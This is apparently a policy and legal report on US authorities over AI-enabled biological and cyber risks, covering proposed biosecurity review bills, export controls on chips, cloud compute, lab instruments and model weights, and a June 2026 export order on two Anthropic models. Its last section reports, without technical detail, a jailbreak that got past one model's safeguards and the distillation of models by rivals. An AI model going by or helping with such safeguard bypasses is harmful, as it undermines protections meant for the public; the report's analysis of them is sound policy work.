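Agencies complied better with a later requirement for AI plans. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a follow-up from January 2025, put compliance at 86 per cent, against 12 per cent under the 2019 order. By then agencies also had to appoint chief AI officers, so a named person was responsible. But the later plans covered the agencies' own management of AI, which is probably an easier subject than their legal power over other people's AI.

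### Homeland Security's 2024 report

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how AI might help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how it might help counter them. The Secretary had to consult other departments, AI developers and outside experts, and submit a report to the president. The report had to describe the types of AI model that might pose these risks and recommend ways to regulate or oversee them.

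Homeland Security finished the report on time in April 2024 and published it that June. It was more a threat assessment than a review of authorities, and it did not go through the statutes one by one to show which needed amending. The department warned that known limits in American chemical and biological security rules, and in their enforcement, could combine with wider use of AI to make dangerous research outcomes, intentional or accidental, more likely. Its recommendations relied heavily on guidance and on cooperation between the government, developers and scientists.

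The order was revoked on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. The revocation did not withdraw the department's report, whose recommendations had by then been public for seven months, or make its findings about weak rules less accurate. But the department had written the report for a president who had left office, and no statute required anyone to respond to it.

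Executive Order 13859 has lasted longer, although most agencies seem to have ignored it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, still includes it in a list of federal AI laws and orders. The order that produced a report on time is no longer in force. Finishing a review on time or keeping an order in force is not enough unless someone has to use the results.

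President Trump's Executive Order 14292, on biological research, came closer to requiring this. In May 2025 it gave OSTP 180 days to develop and implement a strategy for dangerous research done without federal money. Officials had to write a legislative proposal to address any gaps in the government's authority to carry out the strategy. This is a sensible way to turn a review into something Congress can vote on. However, the proposal was to go to the president, and the order did not require anyone to publish it.

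The same order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the federal policy on high-risk research, and 90 days to revise or replace the framework on screening DNA orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House released the research policy in July 2026 and a national screening policy on November 5, 2026. The research policy was about ten months late, and the screening policy was about fifteen months late.

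### Two bills that would order a review

A review that Congress orders by statute would not lapse with a change of president. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed one in the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), introduced on January 29, 2026. Much of the bill concerns mandatory screening of DNA orders, but section 6 would require a review of all federal oversight of biosafety, which aims to prevent accidents, and biosecurity, which aims to prevent theft and misuse.

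The director of OSTP would have 90 days from enactment to assess this oversight and develop a plan for improving it. The assessment would have five elements:

1. A full account of federal authorities and programmes, including which agencies hold them, whether they exercise them effectively, and where they overlap or seem to.
2. Talks with industry and academia about difficulties with compliance, communication and information sharing.
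3. Gaps in funding and other support for research and tools in applied biosecurity, biosafety and responsible innovation.
4. Gaps in the authorities themselves, and whether these hinder effective governance and the assessment of emerging risks and opportunities.
5. An evaluation of how to consolidate guidelines, authorities and regulations across agencies.

The first element is broader than the inventory that OMB wanted, because it covers both whether agencies have a power and how well they use it. The fifth is more questionable, since it covers how the government should consolidate oversight, which seems to assume that it should. The required report to Congress is more open. The director would say what new authorities the government needs, "if any", where it could consolidate existing ones, and whether that would require a new body.

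The director would have to send Congress this report and the plan within 90 days of completing them, and start carrying out the plan within 90 days of completing it. Congress might therefore receive the report after implementation had begun, though both would happen within about six months of enactment.

The duty to begin is the most unusual part of section 6, but the bill weakens it by setting no date for finishing. The director could proceed only "through administrative action in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so only Congress could fill a gap in a statute. Other officials hold most of the relevant powers, so the director would need their cooperation. Section 6 also lets the director decide which agencies are relevant, which is the kind of vagueness that Lawrence and colleagues warned about.

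Some of the bill's deadlines conflict. The assessment is supposed to cover how to consolidate existing rules with the bill's own screening regulations, but the Commerce Department would have a year to write those regulations. Section 6 would also have the director consider lessons from a new testing programme for biotechnology governance, which might not exist until a year after enactment. The director would have to finish the plan first and revise it later.

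In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (2026), Evans, Lim and Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists call 90 days ambitious for an interagency process of this scale but think the urgency is justified. OSTP's record under Executive Order 14292 gives more reason to doubt that 90 days is enough. Evans and colleagues suggest preparing credible options before the bill passes, so that the administration receives a plan rather than "another study that gathers dust".

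A fair objection to another review is that Washington already has enough studies. Section 3 of the bill states that the Government Accountability Office, a national commission and several administrations have identified gaps in biosafety and biosecurity oversight. If the gaps are known, another review could delay the vote on closing them. The best answer is that a full account of who holds which power, and how well they use it, would be useful even to people who already know the worst gaps. The bill also requires DNA screening before the review is complete, and describes the screening as a stopgap.

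Senators Tim Kaine and Ted Budd introduced the *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), S. 4363, on April 21. It would add a review to a threat assessment that the government must already update every two years. Engineering biology is the use of engineering methods to redesign living cells.

| | S. 3741, section 6 | S. 4363, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Director of OSTP, with agencies the director considers relevant | Departments responsible for the biodefence threat assessment |
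| Subject | All federal biosafety and biosecurity oversight | Authorities, regulations and programmes relating to engineering biology risks |
| Deadline | 90 days after enactment | The next time Congress receives the assessment's findings |
| Outside views | Industry and academia | Industry, academia and civil society, including researchers with no federal grant or contract in the past five years |
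| Publication | Report to Congress; no rule on publication or classification | Unclassified findings to Congress, with an optional classified annex |
| Follow-up | Must begin implementing the plan | Must propose detailed legislation and estimate its cost, but need not implement anything |

Neither review provision mentions AI. S. 4363 more plausibly covers it, because it defines engineering biology risks to include the misuse of "methods, tools, or information". A biological design tool fits that wording fairly easily. Under S. 3741, the director could choose whether to include such tools as an emerging risk.

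The requirement to consult researchers without federal funding also makes sense, since they are most likely to know what happens outside the rules attached to federal money. Officials must also draft legislation and estimate its cost, so they have to do more than note that a gap exists.

The most useful statute would probably combine S. 3741's duty to begin and full inventory with S. 4363's draft legislation, cost estimate and unclassified text. It would also need to require publication of the unclassified text, since an unclassified report to Congress can still be hard to find.

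### Should oversight be consolidated?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) as a temporary advisory body, and its commissioners include members of both chambers. It published its main report in April 2025. According to Evans and colleagues, the Commission's recommendation for "foundational biosecurity and biosafety oversight reform" partly inspired S. 3741. Section 6 of the bill would have OSTP determine how to carry out the Commission's proposal to consolidate oversight. Evans and colleagues imagine a central hub for biological risks.

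The case for consolidation is that dividing the work among agencies slows decisions. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, beyond the programme for certain listed pathogens and toxins. Oversight otherwise depends on a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance. A laboratory dealing with one office might find its duties easier to understand, and Congress would know which office to hold responsible for a failure.

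But moving powers into one office does not expand them. If no agency can regulate a private laboratory that works with an unlisted organism, a merged agency cannot either. Consolidation would address overlaps and the lack of a responsible body, but closing gaps in coverage would still require legislation. Reorganisation also has drawbacks. Senator Kaine's office, in *Kaine and Budd Introduce Bill to Boost Safety and Security*, lists recent reorganisations of biosecurity bodies at Homeland Security, the intelligence director's office and the National Security Council as one reason Congress needs new reports.

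A lighter option is to coordinate the agencies. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* describes a proposed National Biotechnology Coordination Office, which would do this for research, regulation, workforce and national security. Each agency would presumably keep its powers, as under the 1986 Framework. The Framework shows that coordination can be enough to sort out jurisdiction, but also that a coordinating office may do little when an agency lets its own rule become outdated.

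### The bills and the 2027 defence act

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. In June, the page for the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on the tracking site wtfvote.us listed no action on S. 3741 after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. In mid-November, the Congressional Research Service still described S. 4363 as a proposal, one of several ideas the next Congress might consider.

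The annual defence authorisation act is the obvious way to pass such a provision, since Congress nearly always enacts one and often adds smaller bills to it. S. 4363 was evidently written with this in mind, since one of its deadlines runs from the enactment of the fiscal 2027 act and the threat assessment it would expand comes from the fiscal 2021 act.

The House passed its version of the fiscal year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, but the Senate did not take up its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8.

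The committee versions contained related provisions but apparently no review of biosecurity authorities. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) lists a section requiring the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models. The Defense Department could not buy models inconsistent with that framework, but the section would not examine what other agencies can do about models the department does not buy.

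On the House side, NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) describes a briefing on biotechnology threats, including "gaps in threat defense". Such a gap might be a missing vaccine or sensor, so officials could give the briefing without discussing any statute. The Commission's list of 13 House amendments includes the coordination office but no review of authorities.

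The Senate text reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would require an annual assessment of how certain AI chips contribute to China's military capabilities, which is another assessment of a threat. Another section would repeal existing reporting requirements. Congress orders so many reports that it periodically has to cancel some, which is one more reason to require action in response to the important ones.

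Negotiators may have added a review late in the process. The Senate committee's bill had four divisions, whereas the negotiated *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine, including one on intelligence and one called "Other Matters". S. 3741 and S. 4363 will lapse unless they pass, alone or as part of another act, before this Congress ends in January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

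## Whether export controls reach software, cloud computing and laboratory equipment

Export controls are among the few powers the US government already uses to license AI hardware. They rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations mainly cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The system suits goods shipped across a border, but a foreign user can get much of what matters in AI and biotechnology by downloading a file or renting time on a remote computer.

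### How an exporter works out whether it needs a licence

The regulations run to many hundreds of pages, but an exporter's main questions are these:

1. *Is there an item, and do the regulations apply to it?* An item can be a physical good, software or "technology", which here means information needed to develop, make or use something. The regulations apply to items in the United States, American items abroad, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology.
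2. *Is it on the Commerce Control List?* Bullock and colleagues put the list at more than 3,000 items. Each entry has a number and usually a technical description. Advanced AI chips, for example, come under entry 3A090.
3. *Where is it going?* Each entry gives reasons for control, which the exporter checks against a chart of countries.
4. *Who will receive it?* BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and people who need a licence to receive items that others may receive freely.
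5. *What will they use it for?* An exporter needs a licence if it knows or has reason to suspect that the item will help make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The last two questions apply even to an item that isn't on the list, because the regulations can still cover it. A company can normally sell an ordinary laboratory freezer to a university in Brazil without a licence, but it can't sell the same freezer to a buyer it knows is making biological weapons.

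"Export" can also include posting non-public data on the internet or showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States (a "deemed export"). BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a specified export.

One part of the regulations restricts conduct even when no item changes hands. Americans and American companies need a licence to "support" foreign weapons of mass destruction, certain foreign military intelligence services, or the making of some kinds of chip in China. Bullock and colleagues call the definition of support extremely broad, since it covers any contract, service or job that the person knows may help these activities. An American cloud company would therefore already need a licence to knowingly rent computers to a foreign biological weapons programme.

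A company that needs a licence can still export if an exception applies or, failing that, if BIS approves its application. BIS decides applications under a published policy, which may be a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review.

### Published information and open-weight models

The regulations generally do not apply to software or data that its owner has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". If a developer lets anyone download a model's weights and pass them on, BIS generally has no power over the model, even when the person downloading it is on the Entity List.

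Open software falls outside the export controls because the regulations exclude published material. Massey attributes this gap to the lack of a transaction, but that isn't quite right, because the regulations could cover a free download. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

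Some models are harder to classify because their licences carry conditions. A term that forbids users from passing on the weights looks like a restriction on dissemination, so the exclusion might not apply. The case for denying the exclusion is weaker if the licence only forbids certain uses, such as making weapons.

The exclusion is part of the regulations, and BIS has narrowed it before. BIS still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has also controlled files posted online that a machine can use to make a gun. It could try to write a similar exception for dangerous biological design tools without waiting for Congress, but it would probably face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about these same regulations, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. No court has settled whether the same protection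 covers model weights. A court might treat them differently because people can read source code and learn from it, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads.

An exception would also have to apply before release, because a later one would make the many people who already had copies potential violators.

### Adding a new technology to the list

Congress expected the list to fall behind, so a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817, requires the president to run a regular process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not cover. The agencies draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investment and the advice of industry committees. They must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect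 its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread.

The process must include public notice and a comment period, an exception to ECRA's general approach, which exempts most of BIS's work from the ordinary duty to consult the public on rules. Commerce then sets the controls and must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China. The State Department proposes the same control to the international groups in which governments coordinate their control lists. If a group has not adopted it after three years, the government may decide whether to keep the control unilaterally.

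BIS opened the section 4817 process in November 2018 by asking for comments on 14 broad categories, including biotechnology and AI. Licensing all exports of machine learning was impractical because it was already in products such as spam filters and phone cameras, so BIS introduced controls item by item. In January 2020 it restricted a type of software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and drone imagery, using a separate, temporary listing procedure instead of the full section 4817 process. The entry is far too narrow to cover an ordinary language model.

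Biotechnology is a better example of the process working as Congress planned. In November 2020 BIS proposed to control software for DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. BIS took comments, and the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls related to chemical and biological weapons, agreed to a matching control. BIS issued the final rule in October 2021. The next year it stopped trying to sort technologies into "emerging" and "foundational", a distinction that had taken up time and made no difference to the controls.

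Eleven months is quick for a rule with international support, but a developer can release several frontier models in that time. The process suits a stable technology that experts can describe precisely, such as a synthesiser and its software. It is much less suited to a model whose abilities nobody knows until it has been tested.

### Advanced chips

Chips are the easiest case for export controls because they are physical goods, few companies can make the best ones, and an exporter can usually tell from a specification sheet whether a chip is on the control list. BIS has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022 and has expanded the controls several times.

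The licence requirement also depends on who owns the recipient. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarises BIS guidance that listed chips need a licence when they are going to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement therefore applies to a Chinese firm's subsidiaries in other countries.

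BIS had to issue this guidance partly because it had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide controls issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. That rule had moved the ownership requirement, which dated from 2023, to another part of the regulations, so companies asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS said that it did. Anyone reviewing authorities after a change of government should check for this problem, since new rules often include parts of older ones.

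Even when export controls cover the right items, officials decide how strictly to apply them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), from the data-centre services company Introl, identifies the chips as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X and lists conditions that include outside testing and a cap on volume. The government's authority covered the same chips before and after the revision, but officials became more willing to approve exports.

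Congress may now take some of that discretion away. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the negotiated defence bill of December 8 would tighten China's access to AI chips, and that the House was expected to vote as early as that week. Lawmakers had been trying since the summer to attach three export control measures to the bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the July effort, which involved the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act.

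The AI Overwatch Act is the most direct proposal. It would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That report appeared four days before the Act's text was released. The Act would leave existing coverage largely unchanged but replace an official's judgement with a statutory ban, at least for a time.

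### Renting the same chips

A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them in a data centre in a third country. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014.

The reasoning follows from the first question in the licensing sequence. The customer sends in work and receives results while the chip stays where it is, so the computing is a service and nobody has exported the chip to the customer. BIS took the same view of hosted software. There was no export if foreign users could run a program on an American server but could not download it or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. On that view, a chatbot's model is not exported when a person abroad asks it a question and receives an answer.

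This made sense in 2009, when companies mostly bought powerful computers because they wanted to own them. It makes much less sense for training AI, because a developer needs the computation and doesn't have to own the computer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of the gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, before the agency had considered public comments. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or owned by a parent there. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't safely avoid asking. BIS will review applications case by case.

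Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note from another law firm, explains the threshold. The control applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the line falls at around 760 of them:

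12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 of these chips would perform about 10^25 operations in a year, the European Union's threshold for a frontier model. Leading developers use far larger clusters and finish in months, so the rule covers data centres well below the size needed to compete at the frontier. BIS adds together "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, but Morrison Foerster expects the method to be one of the main subjects of industry comments.

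The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because BIS thinks they do not pose the same threat. It also requires a separate licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

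#### The legal basis

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls". The rule attaches a condition to the chips. Selling chips to a foreign data centre has always been an export, and asking what the buyer will do with them is an ordinary end-use question. BIS did not declare that renting out a computer is an export, and according to the Wiley alert, the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

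This was probably the safest route available. ECRA gives the government power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items. It also covers some activities by Americans that don't involve an item, but only in areas Congress specified, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. Training a commercial AI model for a Chinese company does not obviously fall within any of those areas.

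The argument is strongest for new sales and weaker for chips that are already abroad. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive, the rule treats the change of use as a new event that needs a licence. The regulations give this some support, because they define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in end use. A reader could still object that nothing has been transferred when the same owner keeps the chips in the same building.

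Data centres that already had such customers on November 19 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Neither their chips nor the use of them has changed, and it is unclear which export or transfer the licence would cover. That may be why the threatened penalty is losing access to future chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a good answer to an accusation that it had been breaking the law all along.

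Opponents can also argue that the House would not have passed a Remote Access Security Act, intended to close the cloud rental gap, if existing law were enough. Introl notes that the vote was 369 to 22. Courts don't give this kind of argument much weight, since a legislature may want to confirm a power or make it permanent. But the Supreme Court's tariff decision shows that some justices do notice when an agency finds a new use for an old statute. However, ECRA shields most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review of agency action, so the question may not reach a court unless BIS tries to penalise somebody.

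The rule also has an unusual origin. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau. The rule is probably still valid, because BIS issued it under its own name, but the officials who must interpret the threshold and process the applications did not draft it.

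#### What the rule does not cover

The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, which suits competition between states but works poorly against biological misuse. A small group planning an attack would not need 760 advanced chips to run an existing model, and it might have no connection with an embargoed country.

It also covers only listed computing items and their associated software and technology. Access to a hosted model still falls mostly under the older opinions on remote software, unless the customer also receives computing above the threshold. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could change any of this.

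### Laboratory instruments

BIS has long controlled equipment for growing or making dangerous organisms, including certain fermenters and DNA synthesisers. On January 16, 2025, it added instruments that only take measurements. The new entry, 3A069, covers advanced flow cytometers, which pass cells one at a time through laser beams and record many features of each, and certain mass spectrometers for identifying whole proteins. Exporters need a licence to send them to China and some other countries.

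BIS justified the control on the grounds that these instruments produce large amounts of detailed biological data, which developers can use to train AI biological design tools. It was concerned that the results could help a foreign military enhance its soldiers' performance, connect brains to machines, develop new biology-based materials or possibly make biological weapons.

The instruments are physical goods with measurable specifications, so they fit the licensing rules about as well as chips do. Their connection to the harm is much less direct, because someone would have to buy the instrument, collect suitable data, train a useful model on the data, get a dangerous design from the model, and make the design work in a laboratory. Hospitals and universities use the same machines to study cancer and the immune system, so nearly all the sales the control affects will be harmless. Some manufacturers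 also build comparable instruments outside the United States, which limits what an American control can do alone.

The control might still be worth having if a shortage of good data is what limits biological AI. But biologists publish much of their data, and published data is excluded from export controls just as open-weight models are, so a country that cannot buy a cytometer can still use published results from other people's. The control also does not affect buyers inside the United States, who need no export licence.

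The question that arose with data centres may soon arise with laboratories. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and automated equipment runs the experiments. The defence bill from the U.S. Congress lists a pilot programme for one. The November 2026 rule covers only computing, so by the reasoning in the 2009 opinion, renting time on a cytometer would generally count as a service too. BIS would have to decide whether to attach a similar condition to the instruments, and could model it on the chip rule.

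### The short-lived control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule was also the government's first attempt to put the weights of general-purpose AI models on the control list. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes its three tiers of countries: close allies could buy chips freely, adversaries could effectively buy none, and most of the world faced a limit of 50,000 advanced chips a year unless buyers met demanding security conditions. A new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), an earlier Wiley alert, the aim was to keep advanced models from malicious actors while letting trusted countries use them.

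The control exempted open-weight models, in line with the exclusion for published information, so anyone who published a model as good as the closed ones would have weakened it. It would also have done little to stop theft directly, because thieves would ignore a licence requirement. It would mainly have affected developers that wanted to place their own weights in foreign data centres.

The AI diffusion rule never had that effect because BIS told its enforcement staff on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The remote-access rule formally repealed it 18 months later and deleted entry 4E091.

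The threshold would have become outdated in any case. Caputo warned in 2025 that rules based on the scale of training would work less well as developers found other ways to improve models. Anthropic's disclosure about the computing used for its 2026 models supports this, since the entry would not have covered most of them.

Closed weights are still subject to the regulations even though the entry was deleted, because unpublished weights count as software or technology. A developer would therefore need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List or to a known weapons programme. The government can also restrict particular models without a general list entry for weights, and in June 2026 it issued an export order on two Anthropic models.

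## The June 2026 export order on two AI models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

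### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched both models on June 9. It intended Mythos 5, which is particularly good at finding software flaws, for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 offered the public much of the same underlying ability with safety filters, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards, Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. The administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback, said a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. On June 12 the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and other officials urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more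 time and information but made no commitment, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Under the export regulations, a foreign person is a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's employees.

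The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an account by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no way to check its users' nationalities in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order, allowing certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to, without sending an export letter.

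Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### How serious was the flaw?

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Both sides agree that an outside tester found one in Fable 5, but disagree about how much it mattered.

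David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. A White House official said that officials had also shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and felt they had proof.

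Another official said the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. This is a reasonable aim if a model can find flaws in systems faster than their owners can repair them.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about. In its own tests, less capable public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. It also told officials that no AI company could yet rule out jailbreaks altogether. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank.

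Anthropic was describing what the tester had obtained, while officials were also worried about what somebody else might obtain from a model with much stronger abilities. The comparison with weaker models is a good answer to the claim that the demonstration itself was dangerous, but it addresses the officials' other worry less well. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how well founded that worry was.

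Later events give each side some support. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, so it was able to fix the problem much as Sacks had asked. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, then agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic might have made the same fix without an order, and the government has not explained why two weeks of negotiation about safeguards had to begin with a worldwide licence requirement.

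Critics also suspected a political motive. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Anthropic was already fighting that decision in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These facts make the choice of these two models harder to explain, but they don't prove that officials acted in bad faith, since officials did have a security report from a company with a stake in Anthropic's success.

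### The legal case for the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which is private and takes effect immediately. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A public rule often follows. No earlier letter had been nearly as broad.

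The letter cited two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, the statute behind those regulations, allows interim controls on emerging technology.

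The letter contained little legal argument, so outside lawyers have had to work out the argument themselves. For it to hold, the models must be things the law can control, and giving someone access to them must count as an export or a "release". At least one of the two grounds must also apply, and Commerce must have been free to act without further procedure.

#### The models are controllable items

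Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the easiest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But the letter named the models, not their weights, and Mayer Brown's lawyers say that Commerce had never treated a model as a controlled item in its own right. They add that the statute defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use something else, and that the letter did not specify what that was.

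The best reply is that a model is at least partly software, and the regulations cover software whether or not anyone needs it to make another product. Naming the whole model should therefore be enough. The premise that a model is at least partly software probably holds for anyone who would receive a copy.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not download it or pass it on, and Anthropic kept the weights secret.

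#### Access is an export or a "release"

The government's case is weakest on deemed exports. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to their home country, even if they are in the United States at the time. But Fable stays on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses it, and under BIS's long-standing opinions on hosted software, that use would not count as an export.

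BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a "release" has to reveal the technology. "Merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough, and "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. Fable's customers never see its weights, design or source code.

Commerce could reply by pointing to distillation, which is training a new model on many answers from an existing one. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied abilities from its models this way. If a rival can reconstruct much of a model from its answers, access to the model arguably reveals the technology.

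The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing a chatbot to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that access to a chatbot likewise shouldn't count as a release just because someone might distill the model.

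The comparison is imperfect because a distilled model can be useful even if nobody recovers the original. But distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so the argument would support restricting customers who send that many. It does little to justify stopping a foreign customer from sending a single query.

The comparison with object code could also weaken the government's strongest argument, which concerns access to the weights by Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, that access is probably a release of technology. But people can't read weights any more than they can read object code. If a court treated the two alike, the deemed-export rule would not cover those employees while they were in the United States. Sending the weights abroad would still be an export.

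Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's *answers* are controlled technology. The regulations cover certain cyberattack tools, so an answer with information necessary to develop or use such a tool might need a licence. The answer would clearly count as released, because the customer receives it.

However, the letter restricted the models and did not mention their answers or identify any controlled tool. Answers that nobody has yet requested also look like "potential access". Commerce could respond that a complete ban was the only safe course if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The order's legality would then depend on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed.

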